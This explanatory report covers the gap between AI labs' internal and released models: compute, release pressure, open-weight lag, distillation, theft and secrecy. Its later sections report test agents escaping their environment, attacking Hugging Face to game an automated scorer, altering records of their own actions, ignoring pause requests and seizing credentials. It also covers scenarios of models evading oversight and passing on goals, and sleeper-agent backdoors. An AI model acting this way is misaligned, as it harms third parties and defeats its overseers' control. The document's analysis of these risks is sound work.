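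The Anthropic shares are Tom's Hardware's estimates from the company's accounts. The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last months of that year are projections. The OpenAI figures also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Counting that would raise the customers' share.

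Anthropic increased its spending on research, training and internal use about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, without reducing the total number of chips serving its customers. Its spending on serving paying customers more than doubled over the same period.

There is no public figure for how much of that went to Claude doing research for Anthropic's own staff. Denain and Wu explain that a lab's research budget also pays for experiments, synthetic data and training.

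*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Neither figure separates spending on customers from spending on research.

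The accounts allow a rough estimate of the sales Anthropic gives up to do research. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue, up from $1.14 a year earlier. At that average, Anthropic gives up $6.80 in sales for each dollar's worth of chips it moves from customers to research. It still devoted about two-thirds of its spending to research and internal use while it was short of chips for customers, which suggests that it expected the research to be worth at least as much in the long run. The lost sales may be smaller than this estimate, because the customers it couldn't serve might have paid less than average.

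Better research agents can make a chip more valuable to the lab than to its customers. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $7 from customers, while a research agent running on the same chip does work worth $4 to the lab. The lab should sell the hour. If the next model raises the value of the agent's work to $10 and customers will pay only $8, the lab should use the chip itself. It would stop moving chips to research once the extra agents duplicated so much of each other's work that their value fell to what customers would pay. The choice therefore depends on whether a better model's value grows faster for the lab than for customers.

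Internal demand is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI's total spending on computing power triples in a year, or grows by about 10% a month. If the agents started at 1% of the total (an invented figure) and both trends continued, they would account for about 20% after five months and 36% after six. With any small starting share growing this fast, OpenAI would soon have to take chips from experiments or from customers to run the agents.

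More efficient hardware and software ease the shortage. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) noted in April that usage was rising faster than costs were falling, and that even record investment was not buying enough capacity.

Scarce chips explain high prices and usage limits better than they explain a refusal to sell. A lab that can't serve everyone can charge more, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, and its staff can keep using the model after its release.

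### Pressure to release

The labs need sales to pay for their chips. Anthropic has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, by Tom's Hardware's count. The five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if sales fall and it doesn't use the chips.

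A lab that keeps its best model to itself can also lose customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow by the company's standards. He says people disliked three of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic could not use Models 2 and 3 to satisfy those customers while it kept the models internal. Two clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, so losing either would hurt the company.

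Some investors have several reasons to want labs to release their models. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude, although they also compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains.

Ordinary shareholders have less influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its leaders could therefore hold back a profitable model without losing control of the company, though they might find it harder to raise money.

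A lab also learns about its models by releasing them. Anthropic's prospectus warns that some abilities may come to light only after deployment. But a lab may learn more about a research agent from its own researchers than from the public, so this reason to release could weaken as internal use grows. The prospectus also describes individual users as a way into larger organisations, because people who like Claude recommend it at work.

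### If internal use became worth more than sales

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Even with no sales, that would pay for about three years of computing power at the third quarter's rate of spending, or about 15 months at $103 billion a year. A lab that expected automated research to produce something far more valuable than its sales within a year could in principle stop selling and use all its chips itself.

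A lab that kept its best model to itself would be taking a large risk. A rival that kept selling access to its own best model could use the revenue to buy more chips, and the lab's research lead depends partly on having enough chips.

A lab can avoid the gamble by selling models that are a step behind its best one, as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Competition wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a public model only has to match what rivals are selling, not what they use internally. If every leading lab held back a similar amount, none would lose customers. This would last until one of them released its best model or a developer outside the group caught up.

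Faster research could also delay releases without anyone choosing secrecy. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A lab that insisted on finishing its tests would then build up a backlog of unreleased models. Anthropic could slow development to let testing catch up, but Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that the company won't do so unilaterally.

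### Insiders outside the lab

A lab that doesn't want to sell a model to everyone can still offer it to customers it has vetted. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, and by early June the company had given access to more than 200 companies and governments.

Anthropic then split its next model into two products. The public got Fable 5, which passes some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, so they also send some legitimate security work to the older model. Organisations already in the Mythos Preview programme could upgrade to Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. OpenAI similarly vets security researchers and organisations, and gave those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

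Selective access lets a lab earn money from a dangerous ability while keeping it away from most criminals. It also gives some outsiders an advantage over others. A security company with access can find flaws and build products that an equally skilled competitor without it can't. The lab decides who gets access, though for GPT-5.6 the government also had a say.

Approved organisations are still behind the lab's own staff. While they were using Mythos 5, Anthropic's employees had moved on to Models 2, 3 and 4. The programmes also select people for security work, so they do little for an academic or a start-up that wants a better model for AI research.

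According to Business Today, some of the people in the November Axios report favour offering labs' best models only through products for business, science and mathematics. A chemist might then get a model's help with a molecule but be unable to ask it anything else. Outsiders would benefit from the model's work, but would find it much harder to test its other abilities or measure its lead over the models they could use freely.

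## What lets outsiders catch up?

Outsiders can catch up with a leading lab by training on the outputs of released models, reading published research, hiring the lab's staff, finding the same ideas themselves, waiting for costs to fall, or stealing the model. Open-weight models provide the clearest evidence of how long catching up takes, because anyone can download and test them.

### How far open-weight models trail

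Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other measurements put the gap as high as ten months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers hacking skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a broader set of benchmarks in April. A separate comparison uses 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones.

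| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag behind released closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | Best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| 17-benchmark comparison, public tests | Best available | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, private tests | Best available | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, broad set of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
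| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

Much of the spread in lags comes from whether a test is public, with longer lags on private tests. The 17-benchmark comparison measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. It suggests that developers of open-weight models may train on public test questions or similar ones. Real work is also new to the model, so the lag on private tests is probably closer to what a user would notice. That lag may be somewhat too long, though, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

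The lag also depends on the skill. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads the difference as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well. He works for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but an older result supports him. DeepSeek's R1 passed several test scores about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview had. Yet on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, no open-weight model had matched o1-preview after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

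Even a single model's score on a single scale can support different estimates of how far behind it is. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, above GPT-5, then eight months old, but below Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. The confidence interval, 148.4 to 159.3, is wide enough to include GPT-5.5's score too. A gap in points also doesn't convert neatly to a gap in months, because new models are released at intervals. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months, not four.

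The measurements also show different trends. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months on hacking tasks, and that the lag later shrank to 4 to 7 months. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

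Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, provided early evidence in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the latest closed models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 averaged 32.2% on a test of writing attacks against known flaws, compared with 76.2% for the leading US models. K3 gained full control of its target in none of 41 tasks, while the US models did so in 20.

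The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so ordinary customers couldn't have got those results, while K3 refused nothing. For an attacker, the gap between the open-weight K3 and the best public model is therefore smaller than the difference in scores. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that K3 solved long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models had first solved some of them only in early 2026.

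### Adding the two lags

All these measurements start from a closed model's release, so they leave out the time the lab's own staff had it before then. Suppose a lab starts using a model in January and releases it in April. Based on Epoch AI's average, an open-weight model would match it in August, seven months after the lab's staff got it. Based on the private tests, a match would come 11 to 13 months after the staff got it.

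The capability gaps also add together. If a lab progresses at 28 points a year, twice the frontier's average, holding a model back for three months adds 7 points to the 8-point gap that Epoch AI measures. The total of 15 points is roughly the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

If a lab never releases the model, outsiders have to wait until someone sells or publishes one at least as good, so the total wait has no fixed limit. The total wait also describes users of open-weight models better than the companies that make them. Moonshot's staff had K3 before its customers did, and the company planned to publish the weights 11 days after putting the model on sale. To compare Moonshot with Anthropic as developers, we would need to know what each had internally on the same day.

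### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Labs do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do it with a lab's model to get part of the benefit of the lab's expensive training without paying for it.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million to Moonshot, and 12 million over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. Better detection could explain some of the increase.

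Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't check its attributions. The US government supports the general claim. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent, though. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025.

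Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation helps. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but couldn't quantify them, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. OpenAI said in a February letter to a congressional committee that Chinese developers combine distillation with synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

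A distiller can learn only from the outputs it can get from the stronger model. The Decoder suggests that this is why K3 is much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming, because Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests and its outputs would therefore contain few examples. This fits Anthropic's account that Z.ai gave up trying to distil Fable 5's hacking skills and turned to models whose safeguards it judged weaker. But Anthropic also says that in its own experiments a distilled model gained dangerous abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. K3 may also just be several months behind in a skill that improved unusually fast in 2026.

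Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never offered to the general public. Once a model is released, distillation can be fast. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and K3 came out on 16 July, so if the agencies are right, Moonshot collected and used the data within about five weeks. For skills that spread that quickly, most of the total lag could come from the time a lab holds a model back.

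This gives labs a reason to hold models back, because people can get around their other defences. Anthropic bans accounts, checks identities and shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning. But *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Claude to students, programmers and hobbyists in China at 70 to 90% below the official price. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations to developers of Chinese models. Uren thinks the US government's short-lived export controls on Mythos and Fable would probably have stopped distillation, but only by keeping nearly everyone from using the models.

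AI research agents make distillation easier by doing some of the work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and study model designs, and SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Agents will do this work better as labs sell more capable ones, but if labs keep their best agents to themselves, followers can distil and use only the older ones.

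### Papers, staff and rediscovery

Outsiders can learn a lab's methods from published research without getting access to its models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company chooses designs before an expensive training run and how it keeps a model improving over long runs of reinforcement learning. A rival can try the same methods on its own chips. Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing such details about its leading models.

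Research agents could shorten the time between reading a paper and having working code, which would help followers most because they have more left to copy. But agents could also reduce how much research is published. Researchers publish partly for credit and career advancement, and agents have no such motive. If a lab's agent finds a better training method, the result may never leave the lab.

Staff who change employers take methods with them, including knowledge of what didn't work, which rarely appears in papers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. If agents do most of the research, fewer people may understand any one method, so a rival would learn less from each person it hired. But a person who supervises hundreds of agents might see more of the lab's work than a specialist does now. There is little public evidence on which effect is larger. In either case, someone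 whose main skill is directing a lab's private agents will be less useful to a company that doesn't have those agents.

Labs also find the same ideas independently, since they build on the same published work and use similar hardware. In a recent example from mathematics, two groups racing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem were apparently following the same route. The best example in AI is Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft, which had long relied on OpenAI's models, had therefore nearly matched the pretraining of a recent one.

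Microsoft isn't a clear example of an outsider catching up. It had a licence to OpenAI's models and trained its earlier Phi models by distilling GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*. The score also doesn't measure post-training.

Automated research should speed up rediscovery for any lab that has a strong model of its own. Zvi quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI on the feedback between better models and better ideas, and this feedback isn't limited to one company. Rivals also benefit from knowing that something is possible. When OpenAI published the steep fall in its log-perplexity, it showed every other lab that pretraining could still improve a great deal, though it didn't explain how.

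### Falling costs

Developers can now reach a given level of capability with much less computing power than the first lab needed. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. V3.2 came out less than three years after GPT-4 and scores about 20 points higher. The estimates leave out the computing power used to train any model whose outputs the developer distilled. The US agencies say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million has the same omission.

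Open-weight models are often cheaper to run as well. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave $12.50 and $0.28. AISI based its estimates for the open-weight models on their developers' advertised prices, so its real costs may have differed.

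Falling training costs help outsiders reach a fixed level of capability, but they don't by themselves close the gap, because the leader can spend its own savings on a better model. If the leader's agents find the cheaper methods and the leader keeps them secret, its costs fall first. Still, a fixed level of capability is enough for many purposes. For example, a programmer who wants to check every line of code may be well served by a model that is a year behind.

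### Theft

Someone who steals a model's parameters gets the model itself, even if the lab never meant to release it. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 this way. Theft is therefore the only route that can take an outsider across the internal-public gap in one step. Automated research makes theft more tempting, because the thief can use a stolen research agent for their own research.

Automation could make models harder or easier to steal. If a lab needs fewer staff with access to its models, attackers have fewer people to bribe or deceive. But agents with wide permissions inside the lab's systems give attackers a new target. A thief gets only a copy of one model and still needs chips to run it at scale. If the lab progresses at 28 points a year, it will have a model 7 points better three months after the theft.

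### Chips are the limit

None of these routes gives outsiders more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute at about 15 ECI points. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power behind GPT-5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. With equally good methods, K2.5 should therefore have scored about 16 points lower than GPT-5. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower. If the estimates are right, better methods, training on other models' outputs and perhaps some tuning to the benchmarks made up the other 14 points.

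That may help followers less than it appears to, because it may partly reflect how OpenAI chose to use its chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5 because it was concentrating on post-training a smaller model. A leader that hasn't used its full chip advantage on one model can still do so. Followers who had closed the gap with better methods would then fall behind again, even if they knew everything the leader knew.

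Automating research makes chips more valuable, because labs also need them to run the AI researchers. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, a developer with the same software as the leader but a tenth of its chips would improve its software about a quarter as fast. Some followers may have better chips than US export controls allow. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to those controls. Klein told Fox News that advanced chips still "very much matter".

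### One leader or several?

One lab could pull away if it automated research well before the others and kept its agents private. Competitors couldn't distil or buy those agents, and might learn little from papers or new recruits. The lab's advantage in chips would matter more as agents replaced people. A member of the team behind OpenAI's figures on research acceleration wrote that recursive self-improvement will "by default" be visible only inside "a few frontier AI labs".

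Even if only a few labs have the most capable models, they can still compete with one another. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was reportedly already finalising a similar model. Both companies have since produced notable mathematics with models the public couldn't use. Labs can also work faster by buying access to their rivals' released models, such as Fable 5, which made people much faster than Opus 4.6 did in METR's pilot.

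Small differences in pace would take a long time to produce a runaway leader. Suppose two labs start level, and one progresses at 30 points a year and the other at 27. After a year they are 3 points apart, or just over a month of the leader's progress. If the slower lab progresses at only 15 points a year, the gap after a year is 15 points, or six months. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025 came from catching up with the frontier, so that pace isn't clear evidence that such a gap is opening.

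The record so far suggests that several leading labs will stay close, with open-weight developers some months behind the models those labs choose to sell. But that record comes from a period when AI had at most roughly doubled the pace of research, so it's a weak guide to what would happen after a sudden jump. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that full automation would make software progress eight times as fast. At that speed, a lab that reached full automation three months before its nearest rival would still be only three months ahead on the calendar, but it would make two years' worth of software progress, at the old rate, before the rival began to speed up.

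## What harm could a wide gap do?

If one lab gained two years on its rivals in three months, few people outside it could watch, copy or restrain what it was doing. A misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could influence the training of its successors while few people were watching. A small group could hold capabilities that nobody else could match or even detect. Governments and the public might learn of a breakthrough too late to prepare. A rival state could steal or sabotage a model whose importance few outsiders knew. Safety researchers outside the labs could end up studying models that no longer resembled the best ones.

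None of this has happened in full, but some of the steps towards it have. Most of the evidence comes from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked another company.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. The company didn't know which model the agents ran on, but said it could be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. The main attacker turned out to be a research model that only OpenAI had and never meant to release.

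OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. The models had weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use. The set included 198 problems that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents rarely gave up, even on problems that looked impossible. Some found a way out of the closed test environment and onto the internet. They shared what they learned on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate.

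OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass off the answers as honestly earned. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get past, so the effort was wasted.

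The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The models got into four accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

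| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
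| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the message board. The public first heard of the attack from the victim. The outside investigation covers only part of the timeline, because OpenAI limited the review to 7 to 13 July.

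In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the breach one of at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that every major lab had found the same problem.

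### A model that shapes its successors

Stix and colleagues describe how a lab could lose control of its own research. In their scenario, the lab gives an internal model the broad task of improving AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers trust it with more. When it meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews and people who want to change its goal, it quietly gets round them and still succeeds, and each success reinforces this behaviour. In time the model hides what it is doing from the developers while helping to build the models that will replace it.

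The scenario is hypothetical, but it has steps that we can compare with the events of 2026:

1. The model learns something its developers didn't intend. This happened at OpenAI, where agents cheated more and more during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training rewarded some of the cheating.
2. The model hides its behaviour from people. The evidence is mixed. In July the agents altered records of their own actions, but they did it to fool the scorer, and investigators could still read the agents' plans in their written reasoning. The sources who spoke to Mills say that some newer internal models write misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them. Her article contains no comparable measurements, as Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't judge how much harder the models have become to control.
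3. The lab uses the model to build the next one. This is now routine. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Model 2 to write code and generate data. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's research model did such work.
4. Too few people check the model's work. This happened in part, since people at OpenAI saw warning signs in May and June and the company didn't act on them. Toner and colleagues expect checking to get harder as research speeds up, because people will have less time to review work that they understand less well.
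5. The model passes its goals on to its successor. This is conjecture.
6. The developers can't take back control. This hasn't happened. OpenAI deactivated its research model after the attack, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

The fifth step matters most, because without it the lab could fix the problem by replacing the model. Two pieces of evidence support it indirectly. In a separate test on 19 July, another OpenAI model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access, Axios reported. The earlier agents had helped a different model, though they hadn't changed its goals. A 2023 study, cited by Delaney and Acharya, also found that as few as 100 corrupted training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output, so a model that generates training data might not need to change much of it. But in that study people chose the examples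 to cause a particular effect, and nobody has shown a model doing the same to its successor in a real lab.

Stix and colleagues also rely on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that a system with almost any ambitious goal will benefit from gaining resources and avoiding interference. Such a system may therefore seek both even if nobody asked it to. The July incident offers some support, since a few agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and credentials for the group. But they were not united, and some got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

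Axios reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The most dangerous version of the scenario requires much more automation than exists now. Models help to build their successors, but no lab has achieved fully autonomous self-improvement, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

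### Power that outsiders can't detect

A small group of people could misuse a perfectly obedient model. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. They might start with harmless uses and drift into serving their own interests, or they might intend to serve themselves from the start. The model could write persuasive messages, find people's psychological weaknesses and run complicated schemes. In the extreme case, the group could seize control of a government. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan, but AI agents could do much of their work.

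The group might also gain power without planning to. If a government came to depend on one company's models for its most important decisions, whoever controlled the models would have influence over those decisions without having been elected.

Outsiders could miss the early stages because a lab that speeds up through better software doesn't need to build a new data centre. There is some evidence for this. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and outsiders could learn the size of the change only because the company let METR in. Insiders have also changed a model to suit their own side. At one point Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Stix and colleagues report that an xAI engineer seemed to confirm this. People outside xAI could notice because Grok 3 was a public product, but they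 couldn't examine a model that only a few executives used.

The later steps are conjecture. No lab is known to have a model that could help its owners overpower a state, and it's unclear from the evidence whether software alone could produce one quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI also have rivals close behind them, which makes it harder for either to keep an ability that nobody else can match.

Lab staff also talk to outsiders, and more than two dozen people spoke to Mills. But a lab could give its best model to fewer people, and those people may be afraid to speak. According to Portfolio, current and former employees of leading labs warned in a 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept staff from disclosing risks.

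### No time to prepare

Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise" because AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with little visible effect until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the lab. Workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely this was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for.

Stix and colleagues give an example in which training methods normally become three times as efficient each year, and an internal model raises this to nine times. Because the gains compound, six months at the faster rate multiplies efficiency by 9^0.5 = 3, which is a normal year's progress. They call this tripling the rate, but the lab is moving twice as fast in the sense that METR uses.

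METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was also about two. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR's includes progress from all causes, while the example covers only training methods. Still, a pace that was hypothetical in April 2025 may have become real at Anthropic within 18 months. The public found out in November 2026, when the change was already well under way.

Hugging Face experienced such a surprise on a small scale when its security staff had to respond to an attack by a model they didn't know existed. Some politicians also seem to have learned of the labs' internal worries from the press. After Mills's article, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly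 Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. But parts of the US government knew more than Congress did, as officials had reportedly asked OpenAI months earlier to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

How much warning outsiders get depends on when they learn about a model. Suppose a lab uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release. A government that hears about the lab's model on the first day has seven months before anyone can download something equally capable, compared with four months if it hears at the release. If the lab's own agents cause the harm, as in July, the government may have no warning.

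Earlier disclosure wouldn't prevent every surprise. Officials could have good information about a lab and still not know whether an intelligence explosion was coming, because new data might not settle experts' disagreements.

### Theft and sabotage

A rival state that copies a released model gets something its engineers might soon match anyway, but it needs the internal model to reach the frontier. Delaney and Acharya worry particularly about China, which could combine a stolen research agent with plentiful energy and a willingness to build data centres quickly.

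There is good evidence that outsiders can get into AI companies' systems. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither incident involved stealing a leading model's parameters. The research organisation RAND rates AI security on a five-level scale, where level five is strong enough to stop the world's best attackers. Google said in 2025 that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with level two.

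OpenAI's agents exposed another weakness in July, when they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. This suggests that a foreign spy who got into those systems, or who took control of an agent already there, might gain extensive access before anyone noticed. It doesn't show that a spy could break in, because the agents started inside. OpenAI has since tightened access to its models' parameters.

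A saboteur would change the model and leave it in place. In 2024, researchers built experimental "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests and misbehaved only under particular conditions. If a lab unknowingly used such a model to train others, the flaw might spread to later generations. No state is publicly known to have planted a sleeper agent in a frontier lab.

Secrecy can both raise and lower the risk of theft. Officials can't decide how well to protect a model if they don't know that it exists or what it can do, and Delaney and Acharya doubt that companies will pay for the strongest protection themselves. But if a lab announces the model publicly, thieves learn what to look for. A lab could reduce that problem by telling the government but not the public.

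### Safety research on older models

Much safety research happens outside the labs, on models that anyone can use. If the labs' internal models behave differently, outside researchers may solve problems the labs no longer have and miss new ones.

The July incident gives some support to this worry. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a model the public never had access to, and OpenAI let them reason for far longer than its products allow. An academic using the public version of a similar model might not have seen the same behaviour. No one outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiment with the original model.

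Mills was told that newer internal models show less of their reasoning. If so, monitoring methods that rely on that reasoning could work well on public models but fail on the internal models that most need monitoring. Mills also reports that an unreleased research version of Claude produced Anthropic's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Outside safety researchers can't study that model, even though mathematicians can check its proof.

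Outside researchers can still learn from older models, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, took part in the July attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. OpenAI had also seen much simpler AI systems cheat on tests a decade earlier. Outside research becomes useless only if the newest models fail in new ways, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

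Releasing models earlier would only partly help outside research keep up. Suppose a lab holds a model back for three months and an outside team then needs six months to study it. When the team publishes, the model it studied is nine months behind the lab's best. That is a gap of about 11 ECI points if the lab progresses at 15 points a year, or 22.5 points at 30 points a year. Releasing the model immediately would remove only a third of that gap.

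### The case for holding models back

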